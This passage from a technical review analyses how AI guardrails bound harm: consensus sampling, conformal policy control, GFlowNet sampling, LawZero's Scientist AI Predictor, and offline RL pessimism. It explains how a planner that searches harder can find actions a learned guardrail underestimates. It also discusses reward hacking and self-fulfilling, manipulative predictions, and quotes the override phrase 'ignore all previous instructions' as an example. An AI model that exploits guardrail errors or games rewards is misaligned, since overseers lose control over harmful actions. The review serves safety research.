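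Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output from consensus sampling is at most R times the average for the safest s models. This holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to define harm. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images, and at R = 4 it always returned an image. The test was easy, because the unsafe source put all its probability on its own images.

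How often the algorithm fails to answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm may fail to answer 35 percent of the time at R = 10. Raising R to 30 lowers this to 4 percent but triples the limit on risk. Language models often overlap very little on long answers, and risk accumulates over repeated calls. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the decision.

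### When the planner changes the data

As a planner improves, it proposes actions that its earlier versions didn't, so old cases no longer represent new ones. This breaks plain conformal risk control, because a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next (*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, 2026). The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), handles a shift by giving more weight to past cases that are more common under the new conditions, which requires knowing how much more common they are. If some are much more common, a builder may need many more cases, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers policies that learn from their own past data, but it also requires someone to quantify the shift.

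When the planner causes the shift, the ratios may be available, because an agent can compute how likely it is to take each action even if it doesn't know what the action will do. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to adjust a new policy, starting from a safe policy whose average harm is known to be acceptable. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities. It raises β from a low value until the reweighted harm in past data would exceed the limit. If the safe policy gives a high dose to one patient in 1,000 and β is 20, the new policy can give it to at most 2 percent of patients before rescaling.

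The guarantee allows a small excess over the limit, the size of which depends on how much β would change if one past case were different. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable and that the weights are exact, although Prinster and colleagues have to approximate the weights. In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80 percent of proposals became infeasible without the cap, while the capped policy stayed within its limit.

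| Method | What it assumes | When the planner's proposals change |
|---|---|---|
| Tempered posterior | The closest candidate is good enough | No guarantee |
| Sets of probabilities | The world stays within at least one model's sets | Holds if those sets are right for the new actions |
| Ball around a fitted model | The truth is within a known distance | Holds where the distance is still right |
| Conformal risk control | New cases resemble the old ones | Fails without known ratios |
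| Conformal policy control | A safe policy, known action probabilities and stable situations | Holds on average |
| Consensus sampling | Some s models are safe on the prompt | Holds for each prompt where they are |

Conformal policy control copes with the change by capping how likely the new policy is to take each action. The cap is zero for any action the safe policy never takes, so the new policy can't take it either. Consensus sampling has no such cap, and its safe models can all fail together on an unusual prompt. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, some of which work on many models.

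## Replacing the exact posterior with a trained network

A guardrail built on posteriors needs the weight of every candidate world model, which nobody can compute outside toy problems. For example, a world model might be a causal graph, which uses arrows to show which variables affect which others and contains no loops. There are 25 such graphs on three variables, 29,281 on five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Bayes' rule requires summing over all of them, and a class that includes programs of any length is far larger.

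*Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance. A developer trains a neural network to output approximate posterior quantities, so each later query needs only a quick run of the network. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes the method for causal graphs. The developer generates many synthetic datasets from known graphs and trains the network to assign a high probability to the graph that produced each dataset. The average loss is lowest when the network's output equals the exact posterior. It is much less clear how close real networks get, and *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that the theoretical properties of fully amortized methods "remain poorly understood".

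### Sampling causal graphs

A *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) builds an object step by step. It is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a reward. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies this to causal graphs. The network starts with a graph that has no arrows, and at each step either adds an arrow or stops. The reward of a graph is its prior multiplied by the probability of the data under it, so a perfectly trained network samples graphs from the posterior.

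Suppose a drug trial allows only two possible arrows, from dose to reaction and from enzyme levels to reaction. The rewards here are invented:

| Graph | Reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 10% |
| Dose → reaction | 4 | 40% |
| Enzymes → reaction | 2 | 20% |
| Both arrows | 3 | 30% |

We can picture the rewards as ten units of water that enter at the empty graph, where one unit stays. The network can add the two arrows in either order, so we can send half of the two-arrow graph's three units through each single-arrow graph. The dose graph then receives 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 units and the enzyme graph 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. At the empty graph, the network should therefore stop with probability 10 percent, add the dose arrow with probability 55 percent and the enzyme arrow with probability 35 percent. At the dose graph, it should add the second arrow with probability 1.5/5.5, or about 27 percent.

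With trillions of graphs nobody can add up the flows, but training can check one arrow at a time. If G′ is G with one more arrow, a correct network satisfies

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

where R is the reward and P_B is the share of the flow into G′ that comes from G. For the step from the empty graph to the dose graph, the left side is 4 × 1 × 0.10 and the right side is 1 × 0.55 × 0.73, and both equal 0.40. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. It depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so nobody has to compute their total.

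A guardrail would estimate the posterior average harm by drawing, say, 1,000 graphs and averaging their harm probabilities. If the network samples correctly, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Deleu and colleagues compared their network, a GFlowNet, with the exact posterior on five variables, few enough to list all 29,281 possible graphs. Over 20 test problems with 100 data points each, the network's probabilities for individual arrows and paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. A harder test used 5,400 measurements of proteins in immune cells, some taken after a reagent had disturbed a particular protein. The score is the chance that a method ranks an arrow from the accepted reference graph above one that isn't in it, so guessing gives 0.5. The exact posterior scored 0.82 and the GFlowNet 0.70. Even with only 11 proteins, the approximation lost more than a third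 of the exact posterior's advantage over guessing.

### Monte Carlo sampling and ensembles

*Markov chain Monte Carlo*, the standard alternative, walks at random from graph to graph by adding or removing arrows, favouring graphs with a higher posterior. In the long run, it visits each graph in proportion to its posterior. But if two groups of high-posterior graphs have only low-posterior graphs between them, the walk may stay in one group for a very long time. A GFlowNet avoids this problem because it builds each sample from scratch, although it can still miss a group it never reached in training. On the protein data, the random walk scored 0.67.

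An *ensemble* is a set of models that a developer fits separately, for instance on random resamples of the data. Ensembles are simple to build, and the disagreement between members is used as a measure of uncertainty. But this measure can easily miss the uncertainty that matters most for a guardrail. In the dosing example, the flat and cliff models fit every resample of the low-dose patients equally well, so a fitting method that is biased toward simple models would choose the flat model each time. All 100 models in an ensemble would then predict that the high dose is safe, although the cliff model has a posterior probability of 12 percent.

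### Why the worst credible model is harder to find

The worst credible harm may depend on a single rare model, which a random sample is likely to miss. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing a given model, a guardrail needs about 3/p draws, where p is the model's posterior probability. In the bandit simulation, the theorem required a credibility level of about 0.00005, which means about 60,000 draws. For the 100-bit program, the level had to be below 8 × 10⁻³³, which means about 4 × 10³² draws.

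Small errors in the network also affect the worst case much more than the average. Models A, B and C had posteriors of 70, 25 and 5 percent and harm probabilities of 1, 2 and 60 percent. If a network never samples C but is otherwise right, its estimate of the average harm probability falls from 4.2 to 1.3 percent, and its estimate of the worst credible harm probability falls from 60 to 2 percent.

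A builder could search for dangerous models by training the sampler on posterior times harm. In this example it would draw C 71 percent of the time. But the guardrail would still need a way to check whether C belongs in the credible set, which depends on the total posterior of all the models ranked above it. A search that finds nothing dangerous also doesn't prove that no dangerous model exists. In another test on the protein data, the best group of equivalent graphs that Deleu and colleagues' network sampled had a lower score than the best one the random walk found, so a network that samples well can still miss the extremes.

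### Error bounds for flow networks

A bound on the distance between a trained GFlowNet and its target does exist. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, measure the distance as the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the network's distribution F and the target R, one in each direction:

D(F ‖ R) + D(R ‖ F) ≤ c × √(2ρL)

L is the average training loss, with a factor of one half in front of the squared logarithm. The constant c is at most 2 if training compares whole building sequences. The coverage factor ρ is the largest ratio, over all sequences, of a sequence's share of the remaining mismatch to its share of the training samples.

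With L = 0.0001 and ρ = 10, the right-hand side is at most 0.089. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the network's estimate of the posterior average harm is off by at most 15 percentage points. Reducing this limit to one point would require an L of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, because each tenfold gain in accuracy requires a loss 10,000 times smaller. The bound barely constrains how often the network samples rare models. If a model's true posterior probability is one in 10,000, a distance of 0.089 would still allow the network to sample it with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

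If training never visits a sequence where the network is wrong, ρ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Hu and colleagues say that the distribution of the mismatch, which ρ depends on, is infeasible to compute. A builder can therefore measure the loss but can't calculate the guarantee that follows from it. Coverage also matters in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), where the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the gap between the sampling distribution and the target.

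### LawZero's Scientist AI predictor

LawZero wants to approximate a posterior over a much broader class of models, namely causal models written in language, mathematics or code. Its Scientist AI design centres on a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety," Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. In the 2026 predictor paper, Bengio and colleagues define honesty narrowly. An honest predictor's answers depend only on the prior, the candidate models and the data, and never on the effects of giving them, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

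The first part of the design separates facts from claims in the training data. An automated process would rewrite every record as either "X is true" or "someone claimed X", and only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results would count as facts. An instruction hidden in a document, such as "ignore all previous instructions", would become a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues specify what this process must achieve but don't provide an algorithm.

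A second network, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might account for a query. For example, if the query is whether a patient will have a severe reaction, the Explainer might generate "this drug damages mitochondria". Suppose the Predictor assigns that statement a probability of 30 percent, and the reaction a probability of 80 percent if the statement is true and 5 percent if it is false. The combined probability of a reaction is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5 percent. The system can average over several such explanations and show them to a person.

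The training objective must be zero if the Predictor's answers match the exact posterior on every query, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues require this property but don't specify an objective. They cite Deleu and colleagues' graph sampler as an early implementation. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

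Accurate prediction doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The prediction is accurate because the player made it come true.

LawZero's remedy is *consequence-invariant* training. No part of training, including the choice of which version of the network to keep, may reward or penalise a predictor for what happens when people receive its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and any later observations of them can go into a future predictor's dataset as ordinary records.

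Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must leave training unchanged. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Publishing a prediction that it will go up makes it more likely to do so, and the probability can be anywhere between 25 and 75 percent. A predictor could steer the number towards +10 by predicting "up" below 10 and "down" above it, and every prediction would be perfectly calibrated. But the mirror image of this predictor steers towards −10, and a predictor that obeys the symmetry must steer equally strongly towards both, so it can't steer to +10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry still allows steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and that outsiders would find it difficult to certify from a network's behaviour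 that its training had this property.

### Why coordinated deception should be rare

Even with honest training, a network that hasn't fully converged might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers behind the guardrail would increase the risk of a specified harm, over the whole deployment, by more than their limit allows. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a chatbot gradually damaging the mental health of 100 users. If this takes 100 wrongly approved messages per user, 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

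Rarity before training proves little by itself, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among randomly initialised networks and training still produces them. The argument therefore compares predictors with similar losses. It divides the range of possible losses into narrow bands and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- K is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of a band.

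At every training step, the share of dangerous predictors in a band is at most K × R. Averaging over the bands gives the theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ K × R

Bengio and colleagues argue that K should be small because training uses no information about the consequences of answers, so it should not favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. Any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation, for example if dangerous networks had unusual gradients.

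They support a small R with a geometric calculation. Suppose the errors of predictors in one band point in random directions in a million-dimensional space, and 10,000 of those dimensions matter for a particular harm. On average, those 10,000 dimensions receive 1 percent of the squared error. The formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ that they receive 2 percent or more.

Real networks probably spread their errors less evenly, because the same weights produce all the answers. One flaw, such as treating every friendly message as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If one network in a thousand had that flaw, the dangerous share would be about one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that the rarity of dangerous networks could disappear if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. They haven't shown that R is small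 for any specific harm.

The assumption about K is even harder to use, because it only requires K to be finite. If training raised the dangerous share from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to one half, K would be 5 × 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁹. The theorem would still hold, but it would only limit the probability of a dangerous predictor to 50 percent. Nobody can compute K or R directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

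### Assumptions and exclusions

The accuracy and safety arguments depend on a long list of assumptions, most of which have only informal support:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realizability | At least one causal model in the class is correct |
| Informative data | Enough data would reveal all that observation can show about the causal model |
| Shared mechanisms | Every future event follows a causal law that also governed some past event |
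| Factual explanations | Facts about the world explain what people say better than patterns of speech do |
| Semantics | The network interprets queries as people intend them |
| Convergence | With more training, answers approach the exact posterior on nearly all queries that arise in use |
| Rarity | Few predictors with a given loss are dangerous, and training doesn't favour them much |
| Guardrail adequacy | The exact posterior, behind the same guardrail, would be safe over a whole deployment |

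The last assumption needs separate support, because the guardrail's limit on each answer doesn't guarantee it.

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and attacks through specially written queries from their argument, which also doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor or multiple interacting predictors. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most for a harm bound, because the Predictor can underestimate harm without any deception.

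### Objections and outside criticism

One objection is that a published prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing if the Predictor announces 2 percent, but customers withdraw their money after an announcement of 90 percent and the chance rises to 90 percent. Both announcements are accurate. Bengio and colleagues require a released answer q to satisfy

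q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

so that q is still the Predictor's estimate after allowing for its own release. If several values qualify, ordinary program code outside the network chooses between them by a published rule, such as taking the one with the lower predicted harm. If none does, the code can take the value that comes closest. The system still influences the bank, but people can inspect and change the rule.

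Another objection is that a system that only predicts will lose out to agents that run experiments and use tools. The reply is that separate code can do those things, with the Predictor checking each action. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises an earlier version of the proposal, arguing that nobody can learn correct causal models from data without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes generally come before effects. The Predictor can also learn from experiments that other people ran, just as Deleu and colleagues' network used data from disturbed cells. That answers the objection for familiar interventions, but there may be no experiments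 on a new drug at a new dose.

The post also warns that the answer to a question like "How can cancer be cured?" might be a plan that involves building an agent. Honest training doesn't prevent this, so the guardrail would have to detect the plan's risk. The post's last concern is that human text would teach the model to play malicious characters. The distinction between claims and facts is meant to address this, but no published experiment shows how well it works.

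In the notes to the April interview, podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that critics also say the approach would be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter because frontier systems are advancing so fast. Bengio says he has since extended the design to capable agents.

LawZero now has much more money to test these claims. BetaKit reports that it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments in 2026 and plans its own computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero's research page lists no measurements of a trained Predictor. The experiments on the page test whether existing language models can detect noise in their internal activations.

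### What a harm bound still needs

The Predictor estimates the posterior average harm, which has no guarantee of exceeding the true probability of harm. A weak guarantee is still possible, because the average includes the true model's contribution. If the Predictor's answer Q is within ε of the exact average, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run,

true probability of harm ≤ (Q + ε) / (δ × prior of the true model)

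The proof is the same as for the weak bound based on the largest product of posterior and harm. With 1,024 equally likely models and δ = 0.05, a guardrail can certify a harm probability below 1 percent only if Q + ε is under about one in two million. Hu and colleagues' bound would guarantee that accuracy for a GFlowNet with ρ = 10 only at a training loss of about 10⁻²⁶.

No published bound gives ε for the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues assume convergence and leave the size of the error from limited computation to future work. They require training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight. If that share is 1 percent, an overall loss of 0.001 implies an average loss of at most 0.1 on those questions, but that doesn't limit the error on any single question.

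The safety theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns harm from the Predictor's own answers. When a planner proposes the actions, the planner can supply the coordination, and one serious underestimate by the guardrail may be enough to allow harm. In an extreme case, a network answers 50 percent to every question. Its answers are probably harmless because they are useless, but it predicts the same harm whether the system acts or abstains, so a guardrail that blocks only increases in risk would admit every proposal.

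The convergence assumption is also too weak for off-data actions. It implies that, with enough training, the queries that arise in use will rarely include cases where the network puts the probability of harm below 1 percent but the exact posterior puts it above 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues point out that such cases may still exist after any finite amount of training. A planner that searches for admissible actions could make them much more common, and an honest network would be unable to identify them among its answers.

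## When the planner proposes actions far from the data

A guardrail has to judge every action its planner proposes, including treatments that nobody has ever given. If the posterior is exact and the true model is among the candidates, searching harder doesn't help the planner get a harmful action past a guardrail that checks the worst credible harm, although that guardrail may refuse nearly everything. Searching harder helps a great deal when a trained network replaces the exact posterior, because the planner has to find only one action whose harm the network underestimates. In tests during 2026, AI agents took actions their developers had not foreseen, so a builder can't count on proposals staying close to the data.

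### Searching against an exact guardrail

Suppose a statistician computes a separate upper limit on harm for each of 1,000 actions, and each limit has a 1 percent chance of being too low. About ten actions will have limits that are too low, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest limit will choose one of those ten actions far more often than a random pick would.

The worst credible harm doesn't have this weakness. If the true model is in the credible set, the bound that Bengio and colleagues prove covers every action at once, so even a planner that copied the guardrail's code and computed the posterior itself would find no action whose estimate is below its true probability of harm.

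The planner might instead try to push the true model out of the set by choosing which data to collect. Cohen and Hutter's proof for the 2020 agent covers this case because it limits how often the true model's posterior falls very low under any policy, even one written by someone who knows which model is true. The planner can still succeed by chance, but the allowed failure probability already includes those runs.

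The bound is overcautious far from the data. The further a proposed action lies from the data, the more likely it is that at least one credible model predicts harm, so a planner that searches there will have most of its proposals refused.

### Two models that differ only on an untried action

The bound for independent data also covers every action at once after an unknown time N, because N depends only on the posteriors. But it requires the candidate models to be distinct, and two models that disagree only about an action nobody takes don't count as distinct. Bengio and colleagues add in a footnote that, in their setup, a model gives transition probabilities only for state-action pairs to which it assigns a probability above zero. Data from a policy that never takes some action can't settle what that action does.

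Suppose every patient so far has taken drug A or drug B but never both, and the planner proposes giving them together. Under the *separate* model, which has a prior weight of 0.99, the combination causes a severe reaction in 1 percent of patients. Under the *interaction* model, which has a prior weight of 0.01, it does so in 90 percent. The models make identical predictions for patients who take only one drug, so the odds in favor of the separate model stay at 99 to 1 no matter how many such patients are observed.

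| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 1.9% | admit |
| Product rule | 1% | admit |
| Worst credible harm, α = 0.05 | 1% | admit |
| Worst credible harm, α = 0.005 | 90% | reject |

At α = 0.005 the guardrail rejects the combination forever, and at α = 0.05 it admits the combination immediately. Both decisions follow from the builder's choice of prior and α, without any evidence about taking the drugs together. Under a description-length prior, odds of 99 to 1 mean the interaction takes fewer than seven extra bits to describe, and a slightly different programming language could easily add or remove that many.

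The product rule is even more arbitrary here. Weight times harm is 0.0099 for the separate model and 0.0090 for the interaction model, so the rule uses the separate model's figure of 1 percent. If that figure had been 0.9 percent, the interaction model would have had the larger product, and the rule's estimate would have jumped to 90 percent.

Even α = 0.005 is too large for a strong guarantee. If the interaction model is true, the theorem requires α to be below δ × 0.01, so α = 0.005 gives a guarantee of 50 percent, and a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below 0.0005. The weak guarantee makes no difference while all the patients take one drug at a time, because the posterior of the interaction model doesn't change. It starts to matter when somebody runs a test that can distinguish the two models.

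Suppose a laboratory exposes liver tissue to both drugs, and the tissue has a 95 percent chance of surviving under the separate model and a 50 percent chance under the interaction model. At α = 0.005, the guardrail removes the interaction model after two good results in a row, but these would happen a quarter of the time even if that model were true. With α just under 0.0005, the guardrail removes the model after five good results in a row, which would happen only 3 percent of the time if the model were true.

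Testing is the right response, but it settles only disagreements about results the test can measure. A third model might predict that liver tissue survives in the laboratory but that patients still have severe reactions. It would pass every laboratory test, so its weight would depend on the prior, as it did for the human-only danger in the fialuridine trial.

### Searching against an imperfect guardrail

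A network that approximates the posterior will give some harmful actions estimates below the threshold. Suppose it misses each harmful proposal with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. If a planner tries 100,000 harmful proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. The network could miss only about one in ten million harmful proposals if that probability is to stay below 1 percent.

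The independence assumption matters a great deal, but real misses are probably correlated. A network that underestimates the danger of one drug combination will tend to underestimate the danger of similar ones.

| How the misses are related | Chance that at least one of 100,000 gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1,000 groups of 100 that pass or fail together | 9.5% | 10 |
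| All pass or fail together | 0.01% | 10 |

Grouping makes failures rarer but larger, because once one action in a group passes, the planner can use all the others. All three rows also assume that the planner proposes actions at random. A planner that learns which proposals pass can concentrate its search where the network is most likely to pass actions it should reject. A miss rate measured on ordinary proposals would then be of little use to the builder.

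These errors might arise even without a search by the planner. In the seminar abstract *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks whether training the approximate posterior could itself create loopholes where it underestimates harm. Training is also a form of optimization, and if underestimating some dangers barely raises the training loss, training does little to correct those errors.

A builder can limit the planner's attempts by having the system suspend it after a fixed number of rejections. If the guardrail misses 1 in 10,000 harmful proposals and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful proposals gets through is about 1 percent. But an overcautious guardrail would reach the rejection limit by rejecting harmless proposals, and the system would then stop unnecessarily.

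### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm probability will tend to pick one for which the guardrail underestimates that probability, even if the guardrail's estimates are correct on average. Suppose 10,000 actions each have a true harm probability of 10 percent, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. About 60 of the actions will pass a 5 percent threshold, and the lowest estimate will average about 2.3 percent. With only ten actions, the lowest estimate would average 6.9 percent. This bias is called the *optimizer's curse*, and it grows with the number of options.

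The exact posterior average avoids the curse if the prior matches reality, as it did in the bandit simulation, because it already accounts for how often unusually good results are luck. That correction doesn't cover a trained network's own errors.

Research on *offline reinforcement learning* has studied this problem most closely. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn reward, and in the offline version it has to learn from a fixed set of past data without trying anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) compares choosing the option with the best estimate and choosing the one with the best lower limit. Three invented treatments show the difference:

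| Treatment | True success rate | Estimate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, some patients | 80% | 78% | 68% |
| Y, very few patients | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| Z, many patients | 75% | 74% | 72% |

A planner that trusts the estimates picks Y and loses 50 percentage points compared with the best treatment, X. A planner that uses the lower limits picks Z and loses five. With R for the true success rate, R⁻ for the lower limit, a* for the best option and â for the one with the highest lower limit,

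R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The left inequality holds because R⁻(â) is at most R(â), and the right one because â has the highest lower limit. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best option's true value and its lower limit, which is 12 points here. Errors about Y don't affect this bound. A planner that uses the estimates has no such protection, because one large error on any option can decide its choice.

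*Pessimism* of this kind is the opposite of what is usually advised for a learner that can experiment. Such a learner should normally be optimistic about uncertain options, because trying them either yields a good result or corrects the mistake. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline learner never gets that correction, so optimism leads it to confidently choose actions that the data barely support. Pessimism avoids those actions, including some that would have turned out to be excellent.

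### Planning inside a learned model

Two research groups built offline learners of this kind in 2020, and their experiments show what happens when a planner optimizes against an imperfect world model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, fit several neural networks to the data, each of which predicts the next state and reward along with a margin of uncertainty. The planner then practises inside the learned model with a reduced reward:

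reduced reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u estimates how wrong the model might be about that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, a policy's total reward in the penalized model is at most its true total reward, so the learner can use it as a lower bound without knowing where the model is wrong.

The theoretical value of λ is very cautious. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, so a possible model error of 0.01 cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees".

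In two of the MOPO tests, success required behavior outside the recorded data. One used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. The other used recordings of a simulated four-legged "ant" learning to move straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. MBPO, an earlier algorithm that MOPO builds on, plans in the same kind of model but without MOPO's penalty.

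| Task | Best run in the data | Without penalty (MBPO) | With penalty (MOPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 14 ± 66 | 2,531 ± 137 |

The penalty made the planner better at planning movements outside the training data, apparently because it steered the search towards unfamiliar movements that the model predicted well. This is encouraging for guardrails because it means a pessimistic guardrail doesn't have to refuse every unfamiliar action. But bodies in a physics simulator mostly behave smoothly, so a network trained on running can predict jumping fairly well. Drug interactions and attacks on computer systems may not be smooth enough for a model to generalize in this way.

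The penalized planner scored higher than the unpenalized one on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a dataset for a hopping robot, collected from a mix of expert and mediocre policies. There the penalty cut the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. A policy that simply imitated the data scored 112.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff, which is closer to what a guardrail does. It trains four networks from different starting points and measures the largest disagreement between any two of them. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the method treats that state and action as unknown. Unknown steps lead to a permanent halt with a large negative reward, so the planner learns to avoid them.

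They compared this with planning in a learned model without this safeguard. At first the unprotected planner did about as well as the existing alternatives. After a few hundred rounds of improvement, its real performance fell quickly on three of the four simulated robots, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model's errors. The pessimistic planner kept improving almost steadily, and its score inside the model never substantially exceeded its real score. The world model stayed the same throughout each run, so the decline came from more optimization against it.

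The theory behind the cutoff also shows how quickly small errors add up. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible score is 100. If the model's error on "known" steps is at most 0.001, the guarantee allows the planner's score in the model to exceed its real score by almost 20.

Data quality also mattered a great deal. The hopping robot scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from random movements. For the ant, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments no offline method can avoid such losses, which grow with how often the best policy visits states that the data don't cover.

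In both experiments, a wrong estimate reduced a simulated robot's reward. A system can have an excellent average score and still occasionally make a terrible mistake, so these results don't show how well ensembles catch rare catastrophes. The cutoff also misses any error that all four networks share.

### Whether pessimism is worth its cost

More recent work confirms that planners exploit learned models. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts a simulated run short when the ensemble's members disagree. Without that step, the resulting policy performed worse than the one it was meant to improve. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to a learned world model for real robots, where a planner that exploits a modelling error can damage hardware.

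Other researchers think the penalties waste too much of what a model has learned. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one common form of pessimism amounts to giving the lowest possible reward to every action missing from the data, so a dose slightly higher than those in the data gets the same reward as a poison. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) drops the penalty, keeps a probability distribution over world models and trains the policy on models drawn from it. This makes better use of models that generalize well, but a model that predicts harm and has a weight of 1 percent will make up only about 1 percent of the draws.

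*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the uncertainty estimate may also be wrong in unfamiliar regions. Its method treats predicted reward and predicted uncertainty as separate goals and produces policies ranging from cautious to bold. That is sensible if somebody can try several policies and keep the best, but a guardrail against irreversible harm has to be right before anyone has tried the action.

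### Learned rewards under optimization

A planner can exploit a learned reward just as it can exploit a learned world model. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output, and then train a language model to score well on it. In a 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton set up a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely matched it on ordinary outputs, then optimized the proxy. As optimization increased, the real reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve.

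Using several reward models and penalizing disagreement between them is the counterpart to the ensembles in MOPO and MOReL. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models, each trained on a random resample of the data, to supply both the reward and the measure of uncertainty. It found that more conservative offline training made *reward hacking*, where a model earns high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, worse when a reasoning model later learned from new outputs. This contradicts the common assumption that such training makes the later learning safer. Staying close to the data during one stage of training therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour once the system starts to leave it.

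When an ensemble supplies both the reward estimate and the uncertainty estimate, an error shared by its members can distort both. If all three reward models overrate the same odd output, it gets a high score and a low uncertainty, so the planner will tend to choose it. A guardrail would have the same problem if one set of networks supplied both its estimates of harm and its measure of confidence.

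### Staying close to an imitation of people

A builder could also try to keep a planner out of unfamiliar situations by penalizing it for acting differently from people. Developers of language models have commonly done something like this by training a network to predict human text, then training it further for reward with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell, explains why this may fail.

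Part of the problem is that divergence depends on direction. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug, and an imitation of the doctor prescribes it with a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it can't rule out that the doctor would. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the doctor's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A planner that always prescribes the drug has an infinite divergence from the doctor, but its divergence from the imitation is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which a moderate penalty may allow.

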